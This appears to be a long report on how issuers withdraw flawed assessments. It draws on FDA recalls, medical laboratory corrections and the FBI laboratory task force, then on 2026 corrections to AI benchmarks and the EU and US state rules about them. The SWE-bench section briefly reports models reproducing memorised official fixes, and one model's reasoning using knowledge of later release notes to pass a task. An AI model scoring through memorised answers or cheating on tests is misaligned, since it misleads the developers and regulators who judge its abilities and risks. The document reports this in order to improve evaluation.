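Under section 7.55 of its rules, the FDA ends a recall when the company has made all reasonable efforts to follow the recall strategy and it is reasonable to assume that the product has been removed or corrected to a degree that matches the hazard. The company can ask the FDA to end the recall but can't make the decision itself, which helps prevent it from giving up on contacting people too early.

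Recalled products are easier to check than withdrawn assessments in that the products can be counted. If a company sold 500 boxes and 430 have come back, it knows to ask about the other 70. Nobody can count the copies of a figure such as "six fires a year", so the issuer has to look for documents and decisions that have changed.

### Corrected results from medical laboratories

Medical laboratories in the United States have a much shorter rule. When a laboratory finds an error in a patient's result, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires it to promptly notify the authorised person who ordered the test and, if applicable, the person using the result. The laboratory must also send them a corrected report promptly, and keep copies of both the original and corrected reports.

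Suppose a laboratory reports a dangerously high potassium level for a patient whose level is normal. The doctor who ordered the test has gone home, and a colleague on the night shift is about to treat the patient. A correction sent only to the first doctor could reach everyone on the distribution list and still leave the patient in danger. The rule therefore covers whoever is using the result, which for the battery assessment would include the insurer and the housing association.

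Keeping both versions lets a later reviewer see what the night doctor knew when she chose the treatment. If the laboratory overwrote the first result, her decision would look reckless. The institute should keep the original battery assessment for the same reason, since the minister may have to explain the subsidy.

The rule doesn't tell the laboratory to find out whether anyone changed the treatment. With one patient and two doctors this may not matter much, because the laboratory will probably telephone and find out anyway. An issuer with two recipients can do the same, but one with hundreds of readers needs something more like the FDA's system. The US Justice Department once tried to manage without such a system.

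### The task force on the FBI laboratory

In 1996 the US Justice Department set up a task force to look into complaints about the FBI's forensic laboratory from Frederic Whitehurst, a chemist who worked there. After the department's inspector general published a critical report in April 1997, the task force concentrated on 13 examiners. It had to find convictions that might depend on their evidence, have scientists review that evidence, and send the results to prosecutors, who would decide what to tell the defendants.

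The task force finished in 2004. A decade later, *An Assessment of the 1996 Department of Justice Task Force Review* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2014) reported how many people the task force had reached.

| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Cases in which the 13 examiners analysed evidence or testified | 7,609 |
| Cases that ended in a conviction | 2,893 |
| Cases that scientists reviewed | 312 |
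| Defendants in the reviewed cases | 402 |
| Defendants who are known to have received the scientist's report | 15 |

Most of the drop from 2,893 cases to 312 happened before any scientist was involved. The task force asked prosecutors whether the laboratory's evidence had been material to each conviction, and generally sent a case for review only if the prosecutors said yes or didn't answer. The task force and the FBI also excluded whole categories of cases, including most of those from before 1985. Two men whose cases fell outside the review, Santae Tribble and Kirk Odom, each served more than 21 years before DNA tests cleared them.

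The number fell from 402 to 15 because nobody checked whether prosecutors had passed the reports on to the defendants, who needed them. The task force's staff had telephoned the prosecutors ahead of delivery, sent the reports by Federal Express and tracked each package. Some prosecutors may have been reluctant to pass a report on because it could undo a conviction that their own office had won.

The covering letters made it easy to do nothing, because they were standard letters that left out what the scientist had found and set no deadline. For the first ten months, the task force used them to ask for a copy of anything the prosecutor sent to the defence. After a change of lead attorney in June 2000, it dropped this request because it had no control over prosecutors and was not tracking their disclosures anyway. This was a poor reason, because the request took only one sentence and was almost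 the only source of information the task force had.

The figure of 15 is a minimum. The files contain 13 letters from prosecutors to defence lawyers, and court records account for two more defendants. Prosecutors also said they intended to tell another 43. If they all did, the total would be 58, or 14% of the 402. Some of the files were missing when the inspector general looked, and the FBI later said it had found further disclosures. The true figure could be much higher, but the task force had no way of knowing it.

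At 15 minutes each, telephone calls about all 402 defendants would have taken about 100 hours. That is a small part of eight years, even for an overworked task force that never had more than two attorneys, three paralegals and a few student interns.

The inspector general confirmed two cases in which prosecutors did not pass on the report. Donald Gates had been in prison since 1982 for a rape and murder in Washington. Michael Malone, an FBI hair examiner, had given evidence against him. The FBI took more than seven months to start the requested review, and a scientist then found in 45 minutes that Malone's work was inadequately documented. The task force confirmed that federal prosecutors in Washington had received the report in 2004, but they never gave it to Gates or his lawyers. DNA tests cleared him in December 2009, after he had spent almost six more years in prison.

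The other man, John Huffington, was serving two life terms in Maryland. His lawyer heard about the scientist's report from a journalist, more than 12 years after the task force had sent it to the state prosecutor. A court later reversed his conviction.

### Defendants on death row

The review included 64 defendants sentenced to death, and the FBI took almost five years to identify them all. Task force members remembered giving these cases priority, but the inspector general found little sign of it. The task force's first batch of 60 referrals to the FBI included four death-row defendants, but the task force didn't point them out in the covering letter.

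Texas executed Benjamin Boyle four days after the inspector general's report of April 1997, before anyone had identified his case as one of Malone's. The prosecutor later said Boyle would not have been convicted of a capital offence without Malone's testimony. The scientist who reviewed the evidence called the testimony overstated and incorrect. Boyle never had the chance to ask a court to reconsider his sentence, though it might still have upheld the sentence on other evidence.

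Two other men, Michael Lockhart and Gerald Stano, were also executed before the task force identified their cases for review. According to the FBI, the examiner in those cases had found nothing linking them to the crimes, so a notice would probably have made no difference to them, but nobody at the task force knew this at the time.

The task force sent eight of the 64 defendants' cases to scientists, and the inspector general found evidence that two of those eight defendants received the reports. Billy Irick's prosecutor passed his on within three weeks, and Irick used it to seek a new trial, without success. Brett Bogle's report took almost nine months to reach him. Some of the other 56 cases may not have needed a review, for example because the examiner had found no match. But prosecutors' opinions on whether the evidence mattered were missing for 24 of the 64, so the task force could not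 tell whether many of the cases needed one.

In April 1997 nobody could have given the Texas authorities a list of affected prisoners, but the department could have told every state that the work of certain examiners was in doubt and asked it to check before carrying out an execution. The warning would have been imprecise, and most checks would have found nothing, but no other kind of notice could have reached Texas within four days.

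The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General recommended that the department notify the defendants in all of the roughly 2,900 cases, starting with the 402, and track each notice. The department didn't need to send a notice where there was definite evidence of an earlier one, where a court had already considered the laboratory's errors, or where a prosecutor had credibly decided that the evidence didn't matter. The office reported that the department and the FBI agreed to all the recommendations.

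### The review of hair evidence

A second review had begun in 2012, after DNA tests cleared three men whom FBI hair examiners had helped to convict. It covered cases in which examiners compared hairs under a microscope, mostly before DNA testing of hair became routine. Such a comparison can show that two hairs look alike. Nobody knows how many other people have hair that looks the same, although examiners had often told juries otherwise.

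This time the FBI and the Justice Department worked with two outside groups: the Innocence Project, which tries to free wrongly convicted people, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). Norman Reimer, the association's director, described the arrangement in The Champion's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*. The four bodies agreed in advance which kinds of statement went beyond the science, and how to settle disagreements about a transcript. They also agreed on a process to ensure that the department notified the defence lawyers, the defendants or both.

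This design was much better because notices no longer depended on a prosecutor's willingness to pass them on, and two of the four partners wanted defendants to receive them. In federal cases the department also agreed not to argue that a defendant had raised the issue too late. This mattered because a defendant who learns of an error after the appeal deadline can otherwise do little about it.

By March 2015 the FBI had identified nearly 3,000 cases and reviewed about 500. In 268 of the reviewed cases, an examiner had testified against the defendant at trial, and the testimony contained errors in 257 (96%). At least 35 of these defendants had received death sentences, and 33 of their cases contained errors. States had already executed nine, according to the Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony in at least 90% of Microscopic Hair*. An error in the testimony doesn't mean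 that the defendant was innocent, since the jury may have had plenty of other evidence.

The main obstacle was finding the trial transcripts, since some of the trials had taken place 30 or more years earlier. If 96% of the transcripts reviewed contain an error, a defendant whose transcript is lost should probably receive a notice too, provided other records show that an FBI examiner testified against them. Likewise, if the battery institute finds that nearly every test in oven 3 ran cold, it shouldn't wait for the remaining tests' missing temperature logs before writing to people.

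The partners also saw that the error had spread through teaching, because the FBI had trained many state examiners who could have made the same claims in state courts. A search of FBI files would not find those cases. The FBI and the department agreed to encourage states again to run their own reviews. By the time Reimer wrote, such efforts were under way in four states.

The 2015 figures measure errors in testimony, not how many defendants had received a notice. They therefore can't establish that the new process worked better in practice, though there are good reasons to expect that it did.

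### What citations reveal

Anyone can check whether later papers cite a retracted article, even though journals don't follow up with individual readers. In an early check, published in *JAMA* in 1998, John Budd and colleagues read 299 citations of retracted biomedical articles, all published after the retractions. Nineteen of them, or about 6%, mentioned the retraction.

Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in 2021. They used software to collect 13,252 passages that cited papers after their retraction, and 722 of the passages (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Bakker's 2025 figure of about 5% may well be this same result, in which case it isn't evidence about the years since 2021.

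Over that period, databases began to label retracted papers more clearly. Since 2019 Zotero, a free program for managing references, has checked its users' libraries against Retraction Watch's data and warned them about retracted papers. It is unclear how much difference such warnings make. The share of citations that mention a retraction is a poor measure of the warnings' effect, because an author who sees a warning will often delete the citation.

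The number of citations that still treat a retracted paper as sound is a more informative measure of an alert's success than the share that mention the retraction. Suppose 100 authors are about to cite a retracted paper. Five know about the retraction and mention it, and 95 don't know. An alert then reaches 60 of the 95, who all delete the citation. The number of citations that treat the paper as sound falls from 95 to 35. Only five of the 40 remaining citations, or 12.5%, mention the retraction, which looks like a failure even though 65 of the 100 authors knew about it.

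An issuer can use the same measure. Every few months the institute should repeat its search for the withdrawn figure and count the new documents that present it as sound. If a document written after the notice does so, the institute should telephone its author, who either missed the notice or ignored it.

### How many people to ask

An issuer that has traced hundreds of readers may not have time to telephone them all, but it can call a random sample to estimate an upper limit on the share who missed the notice. Suppose it calls 60 readers and all of them confirm that they received it. If 5% of all readers had missed it, the chance of getting 60 confirmations would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The issuer can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% missed it.

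The shortcut is to divide three by the sample size, which works because 0.05 is roughly *e*⁻³. It is accurate enough for samples of 30 or more, as long as everyone in the sample confirms.

The number of people in the sample matters most here. The FDA's levels set the sample size as a percentage, which suits a long list of customers much better than a short one. The table gives the largest share of the list that could plausibly have missed the notice if everyone in the sample confirms. The shorter list has 265 names, as in the earlier example of an issuer with 40 recipients and nine derived products.

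| List | Level C (10%) | Level D (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 265 readers | 27 calls, up to 10% missed | 5 calls, up to 45% missed |
| 10,000 readers | 1,000 calls, up to 0.3% missed | 200 calls, up to 1.5% missed |

Five phone calls that go well provide very little evidence that all 265 readers received the notice and acted on it. An issuer with a list that short should choose a fixed number of calls, such as 60, rather than a percentage of the list.

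People who don't answer must count as missed until someone reaches them, because people who ignore telephone calls may well ignore notices too. If 48 of the 60 confirm and 12 don't answer, counting the 12 as missed gives an estimate of 20% and an upper limit of about 30%. Dropping them and dividing three by 48 would put the upper limit at about 6%.

A sample also covers only the bodies on the list. The two searches found 38 relying bodies and, by the earlier estimate, probably missed at least 12. Even if all 38 have the notice, it has probably reached at most 76% of relying bodies (38 of 50). Sampling the 38 more thoroughly would not change this, so the effort should go into tracing the missing bodies.

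Asking "What fire rate are you using now, and where did you get it?" is a better test than asking "Did you receive our notice?", because people may say yes to the second question without checking their inbox. The caller can also ask for a copy of one corrected document.

### Readers to check one by one

Suppose the energy minister is one of the 265 readers and her office lost the notice. A random sample of 60 has a 23% chance of including her. If it doesn't, everyone sampled may have received and acted on the notice while she still promises that there will be only six fires a year. A limit of 5% on the share of readers missed allows for about 13 people, and the issuer can't tell from the sample whether she is one of them.

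For most readers this is acceptable, because one uncorrected leaflet does limited harm. The issuer should check individually on any reader whose mistake could do serious damage or keep many others from hearing about the withdrawal. This includes senior readers who need to be told in person, anyone about to make a hard-to-reverse decision, and anyone who has used the assessment to produce something with its own readers. The 64 defendants on death row clearly belonged in this group.

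In the example of 265 readers, the issuer would need to check individually with the nine authors and perhaps six decision-makers, and could then sample 60 of the remaining 250. One person could finish these 75 conversations in a week or two.

### When to close a withdrawal

An issuer that never closes a withdrawal will probably just stop working on it when something more urgent comes up. The task force on the FBI laboratory simply stopped, and according to its former members it never issued a final report. It is better to write the closing conditions into the plan before sending the notice, when nobody is tired of the subject yet. An issuer could reasonably close a withdrawal when it has met these conditions:

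1. The log gives a named person for every traced relying body, with either their reply or a record of repeated attempts to reach them by more than one method.
2. Every reader who needed an individual check has acknowledged the notice and said what they will do differently.
3. The author of each derived product has supplied the corrected version and a copy of the onward notice.
4. For each decision that depended on the assessment, someone with the authority to change it has either done so or recorded why it still stands.
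5. Everyone in a random sample of the other readers has confirmed. If anyone in the sample missed the notice, the issuer has found out why and contacted everyone whom the same fault could have affected.
6. A search of documents from the past three months finds no new use of the withdrawn claim as if it were sound.

Someone who neither wrote the assessment nor sent the notice should decide whether the issuer has met them. At the institute, this can't be Ingrid Maas, because she ordered the withdrawal, but a board member might do it. The closing report should give the same counts as an FDA status report and list every exception by name.

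Some recipients usually won't confirm or act on the notice, because the issuer can't force them to. If the housing association still hasn't answered after two emails, several calls and a visit, the institute can write to the association's regulator and put up notices in the hallways where the batteries are. It can then close the withdrawal with the association listed as unresolved, but it should keep the log and reopen the case if the old figure turns up again.

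## How corrections to AI evaluations have travelled so far

An AI evaluation scores a model on a set of tasks, such as fixing software bugs or solving mathematics problems. Researchers call a set that many people use to compare models a *benchmark*. A developer's managers consult the scores when they decide whether to release a model, and its board may see them when it reviews that decision. Government institutes and regulators use the scores to follow what new models can do, customers to choose products, forecasters to project trends, and other researchers to compare with their own results. Anyone can copy a score from a public web page, so the organisation that published it usually has no list of recipients.

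The evaluations below all measure a model's abilities, not the chance that it will harm somebody. Using them to assess risk requires a further judgement about what a model with those abilities might do.

Between February and July 2026, four organisations corrected well-known evaluations or withdrew support for them: OpenAI, which develops models; METR, a nonprofit that tests them; Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress; and ARC Prize, which runs a series of reasoning tests.

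| Date | Evaluation | What happened | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | OpenAI stopped reporting scores and advised others to stop. | Withdrawal |
| 3 March | METR's time horizons (mostly software tasks) | METR fixed a statistical mistake. | Correction |
| 14 April | ARC-AGI-3 (games without instructions) | ARC Prize changed the scoring rule. | Revision of the method |
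| 12 June | FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems. | Correction |
| 8 July | SWE-bench Pro (harder software tasks) | OpenAI retracted its recommendation. | Withdrawal of a recommendation |

### METR's time horizons

METR has about 230 tasks and an estimate of how long each would take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model can work unattended.

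To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If *h* is the horizon and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the predicted chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*). When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

In a post of 20 March, METR (2026) explained that its software had also been penalizing large values of *β*. This technique, called regularization, can stop a curve from following noise too closely, but here it made every curve a little too flat.

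If a model completes 90% of half-hour tasks and *β* is 0.75, the formula puts its 50% horizon at 9.4 hours. If a penalty pushes *β* down to 0.70, predicted success falls more slowly as tasks get longer and doesn't reach 50% until 11.5 hours. Removing the penalty then cuts the horizon by 19%. METR fits the curve to every task rather than a single point, but removing the penalty shortens the horizon in the same way.

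The fix reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The penalty had tended to lower weak models' horizons, so the fix raised those slightly. The penalty affected the strongest models most because METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, which leaves little data to constrain the far end of their curves. Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model on this measure, has a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, so its uncorrected figure could have been as high as 15 hours.

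METR changed the values on its live page on 3 March and added a line to the update log: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." The line doesn't give the size of the change. A post published 17 days later does, with a chart of every model before and after the correction. Until then, a reader of the log needed a saved copy of the old page to work out how much the values had changed.

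METR had given much better notice of a larger change in January, when it replaced version 1.0 of its estimates with version 1.1 (METR, 2026). It published a table with each model's old value, new value and percentage change. The estimate for GPT-5 rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell 57%. METR had removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and altered 53, together 40% of the total, generally because a description was confusing, a model could easily cheat or the scoring contained errors. It had also added 73 tasks.

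The March correction is also small compared with the uncertainty METR had already published. In January, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729. A 20% cut would bring this to 256 minutes, well inside the range. The March post lists other reasonable choices that would change the estimates as much or more. Leaving out public tasks would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Allowing for errors in the estimated task lengths might lower the leading models' horizons by around 30%, though METR is very unsure of this. A forecaster who takes 20% off the old figure and treats the result as exact would be ignoring this uncertainty.

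### The coding benchmarks that OpenAI stopped recommending

SWE-bench Verified began as a correction to SWE-bench, an evaluation released in 2023 that used real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model had to write a fix that passed hidden tests. Some of those tests rejected correct fixes, and some bug reports left out information that a programmer would need.

*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents a cleaned set of 500 problems from the SWE-bench benchmark, released by OpenAI and the benchmark's creators. They had screened 1,699 problems with the help of 93 software developers and rejected 68.3% of them. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new set. The new set had a larger share of easy problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, so the original had understated what models could do.

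Eighteen months later OpenAI withdrew its support for the cleaned set as well. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how engineers audited 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a programmer who wrote a correct function under another name would fail.

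OpenAI also found that some of the answers had been in models' training data, which researchers call *contamination*. When it prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with hints or a problem's reference number, each could reproduce details of the official fixes. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning showed that it had used its knowledge of later release notes to guess a parameter that the description didn't require.

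These faults push scores in opposite directions. If all 82 faulty problems were impossible to solve honestly, the best honest score would be about 84%. The leading score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which might have looked like a slowdown in AI progress when models were really nearing the limit of the test. Contamination lets a model score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure. OpenAI didn't publish corrected scores, and it would be unwise to assume the two errors cancel out.

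OpenAI advised other developers to stop reporting the benchmark and to use Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro instead. It retracted that advice four and a half months later, on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while a separate team of engineers put the number at 249. Some tests were too strict, and others were so weak that they passed incomplete fixes.

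The leading score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the leading model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10% of the benchmark, even if it solved every sound one. Neither a high score nor a failure on any single task can therefore be taken at face value.

*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), shows how organisations come to rely on a benchmark like this. By April the nonprofit was publishing SWE-Bench Pro results on its dashboard of AI progress. It had checked its set-up by reproducing the scores that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4. But that check can only reveal differences between the two set-ups, so it would not detect a misleading score if both used the same broken tasks.

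### From a benchmark to a judgement of danger

SWE-bench Verified has the clearest connection to risk. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to judge whether a model could cause severe harm. In 2024 the company said SWE-bench was one of several evaluations it used as part of the framework to track the "Medium" level of risk from models acting on their own.

A test that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. In its July post, OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent *safety cases*, the arguments developers make that a model is safe enough, and advises developers to examine results carefully. But neither that post nor the February one identifies an earlier risk assessment that used the faulty scores, or reports whether its conclusion still holds.

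The risk level may well have been the same without SWE-bench, which was one input among several. But a board member who approved a release can't learn this from OpenAI's public announcements. She would have to ask which evaluations supported the risk level and whether leaving out the coding score changes it. Whoever wrote the assessment could probably answer in an afternoon if they had kept a record of its inputs.

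In August 2026, more than five months after the withdrawal, OpenAI's original 2024 announcement also had no notice that OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark. The page still described it as a more reliable test and linked to a download. OpenAI controls the page, so the missing notice would be among the easiest faults to fix.

### A mathematics set and a set of games

Epoch AI warned readers about possible errors in its FrontierMath benchmark before it had finished checking them, as a journal does when it issues an expression of concern. FrontierMath contains several hundred very hard problems, nearly all of them secret so that models can't learn the answers. On 11 May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI thought most of the flags were valid and promised corrected scores after people had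 checked them.

The corrected set followed 32 days later, on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Together these make up 42% of the original 350, more than the warning had suggested.

Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, and removed 7. If the recorded answers to all 19 were wrong, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored only 62%. Claude Fable 5, the leading model at the time, scored 88% on the corrected set.

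The same day, Epoch AI told subscribers to its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), that model rankings were similar but scores were higher across the board. Reporting both facts is useful because readers rely on the benchmark for different things. A customer who chose the top-ranked model probably has nothing to change, but a forecaster who inferred from the old scores that research mathematics was still well beyond AI needs to revisit that conclusion.

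Epoch AI's changelog also links to the old version, so a researcher can find out what an earlier paper measured. This matters more than usual because outsiders can see only 12 of the problems. They had little chance of finding the errors, and they can't easily check the corrections.

In April, ARC Prize changed how it scores ARC-AGI-3, rather than repairing a faulty question. The benchmark consists of games whose rules a player has to discover, and the score depends on how efficiently an AI system plays compared with people. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that the standard of comparison on each level changed from the second-best human to the median one. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score on a level from 1 to 1.15 times the human standard, and updated 15 of the games.

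Suppose the second-best person finishes a level in 20 moves, the median person in 30 and an AI system in 40. If the score were simply the human's moves divided by the system's, comparing the system with the median person instead of the second-best would raise its score from 50% to 75% without it playing any better. A system that needed only 24 moves would go from 83% to the new maximum of 115%.

The changelog gives both the old and new rules, which many corrections don't, but it omits the effect on any model's score. On the same day, ARC Prize published a post about measuring human performance on the test. The change came 20 days after the benchmark's launch, when the best AI systems scored below 1%, so it is very unlikely to have altered the conclusion that people were far ahead. It matters more to anyone comparing a March score with a later one, because the new rule may account for part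 of the difference.

### Following METR's figures into other documents

METR's figures suit a small trace of how corrections spread, because people use them to argue about when AI will match human ability. The table covers three METR publications and two essays that argue from or about its measurements. All five discuss the figures directly, so they can't show how often a correction reaches someone who only quotes a time horizon in passing.

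| Document | What it uses | What the correction means for it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's live page | The horizon of every model it lists | METR corrected the values in March. |
| METR's January post | Horizons and growth rates from before the fix | The live page supersedes its values for recent models. |
| METR's progress report | A summary of the time-horizon work | It mentions the correction. |
| *METR Time Horizons* | The growth rate, as evidence about when AI will match people | Its opening had no note of the fix on 16 March, but the argument changes little. |
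| *How to game the METR plot* | The number of tasks of each length | Its main criticism doesn't depend on the fix. |

The January post was the source of the widely repeated claim that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Anyone who copied its table before March has the uncorrected values. METR (2026) lists "a modelling error correction" in its progress report, next to its other work on time horizons, so readers of that report at least know there is a correction to look up.

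*METR Time Horizons* builds on the January estimates. It argues that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024, which suggests a median of three years until AI matches human ability in general. Thirteen days after METR's fix, the top of the essay still made this argument and did not mention the fix.

The 20% cut barely changes the conclusion, though the author should add a note. At tenfold growth a year, horizons grow 25% in about five weeks, which is enough to undo the cut. The cut also lowers the growth rate slightly. If horizons appeared to grow a hundredfold over two years, cutting the final value by 20% makes that eightyfold, or about ninefold a year instead of tenfold. A three-year forecast depends far more on whether the trend will last and whether success on software tasks is good evidence about AI in general.

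In METR's original set, only 14 tasks had estimated lengths between one and four hours, the range where the leading models of 2025 mostly had their horizons. *How to game the METR plot* argues that nobody should base claims about the arrival of human-level AI, or about which country is ahead, on so few tasks. Fixing the regularization does not change those tasks. METR's larger January set helps, though people had timed only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

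METR partly shares the worry. In January, METR (2026) published a note giving the view of one of the original paper's main authors that many readers overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. The fix came six weeks later, so readers had been told to treat the figures as rough before they learned that some were too high.

The correction would matter much more to a reader with a fixed threshold. A company that had promised to add security measures once a model's horizon reached 14 hours would have to act on the uncorrected figure of 15 hours for Opus 4.6, but not on the corrected figure of 12. The company should also recognise that a rule this sensitive to a modelling choice is a poor one, but it can only do so if it hears about the correction.

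A direct claim about harm can be harder to trace than a benchmark score. In 2025 MIT Sloan withdrew a working paper that attributed 80% of ransomware attacks to AI. People can repeat a figure like that in a headline or on a slide without naming the paper, so a search for it has to include wordings such as "four in five".

### Readers who return and readers who have a copy

These organisations published their corrections on public pages, in changelogs and, in Epoch AI's case, in a newsletter. This works well for readers who return to the source before reusing a number, and it works for websites that link to METR's live page instead of copying the graph. But a board paper or saved spreadsheet won't be corrected unless its author hears about the correction and decides to act on it.

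There is still a strong case for the practice. It discloses matters that an issuer might prefer to keep quiet. METR published its mistake along with several other reasons why its headline figures might be too high, and OpenAI retracted advice it had given less than five months earlier. METR also makes its data and analysis code public, so a forecaster can rerun an argument with the corrected values without waiting for METR to do it.

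A public notice is also quicker than an academic retraction, which often takes years. Epoch AI went from a public warning to a corrected set in about a month. If it had first tried to identify everyone who had ever quoted a FrontierMath score, the faulty scores would have stayed up longer and misled even readers who check the page. For most of these readers a public notice is enough, since an out-of-date benchmark score in a blog post does little damage.

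It is easier to praise how quickly organisations responded to faults than how quickly they found them. SWE-bench Verified had been in use for 18 months when OpenAI withdrew its support. METR gives the date it fixed its mistake but not the date anyone first noticed it, so outsiders cannot tell how long the correction took.

Some bodies that relied on an evaluation partly fill the gap by marking their own copies. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, where the institute reports its own runs of the benchmark, now has the label "Flawed" beside the name. Readers who never saw OpenAI's announcement will see the warning next to the scores. No rule required Epoch AI to pass on the warning.

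A few changes would improve the practice without slowing it down. METR could have put "up to 20% lower for recent models" in its log on 3 March if it knew the size of the change by then, or added it later if not. OpenAI could put a warning at the top of its 2024 page. Each organisation could also write to the few readers whose use of a score has serious consequences, such as a developer that used it in a safety case or a government institute that advises ministers. Many of these readers publish the documents that use the score, so an hour of searching would find some of them, and one email to each would be enough to start with.

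## Withdrawing an AI evaluation: legal duties and a worked example

As of December 2026, a developer that finds a mistake in one of its own AI safety tests may have to correct a document and inform a regulator. But neither the EU nor any of the three American states with laws on the most advanced models clearly requires the developer to tell the customers, researchers and other companies that relied on the result.

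### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm from the most capable models. Companies can meet these duties by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or by other means. The Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The lead drafters of the code's safety and security chapter expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

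Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the code writes a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this justification. The code's examples include changes in the model's abilities, serious incidents, and developments suggesting that the risk assessment was "materially inaccurate". A scoring fault that hid a dangerous ability would qualify. The company must then reassess the risks, though it needn't repeat work that is still sound. The updated report needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why.

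The company should finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. Once its own managers approve the update, it has five business days to send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A company that spent two months approving the update could still meet the five-day deadline, and the only safeguard against such a delay is the requirement to finish within a reasonable time.

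The company can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report and the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. But the code offers this extension to help companies put models on the market, so it is poorly suited to a model already on sale.

Companies can make the trigger less vague themselves. The code requires each Model Report to list foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail, and a company could include "a scoring error of more than three percentage points" in that list.

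If the risks turn out to be unacceptable, the company must also restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. Its duties to outsiders are much weaker. It must publish a summary of the updated report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the safety chapter doesn't require it to write to anyone who used the old report. The closest duty is in the code's transparency chapter, where companies commit to keeping their model documentation current and giving relevant information to firms that intend to build on the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. A corrected danger score could count as relevant information, but a company could argue that the commitment covers only technical documentation.

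### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 covers "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It mainly addresses catastrophic risk, such as a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident. The law places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

These large developers must publish a safety framework, and must publish any material change to it within 30 days. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments. The law has no similar rule for correcting a transparency report later. If the model hasn't changed and only its score was wrong, the developer doesn't have to publish a new report.

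Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Most of the incidents the law defines involve actual harm, so a wrong score would not normally count as one. Large developers also send the office summaries, by default every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. A corrected score might reach the office in one of these summaries.

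SB 53 doesn't require developers to warn people who relied on an assessment, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception probably protects a developer that published a score before anyone found the fault. It would be hard to invoke if the sales team was still quoting the score a month after the correction. It is less clear whether leaving the old report online counts as making a statement, so a careful developer would mark the report immediately.

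The law also requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a developer's framework promises to notify everyone who relied on a withdrawn assessment, failing to notify them would break the law. A developer could therefore make itself legally bound to notify them, a duty the law doesn't otherwise impose, although its lawyers may advise against it.

New York's governor signed the final version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers replaced much of the original bill with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. However, developers have 72 hours to report incidents in New York, compared with 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The report can be brief,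 and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists its contents as the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model.

New York's law also appears to impose no duty to tell the bodies that relied on a withdrawn evaluation. But a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules, and according to MultiState, it may consider further reporting or publication requirements. New York could perhaps add the duty by rule, without passing another law.

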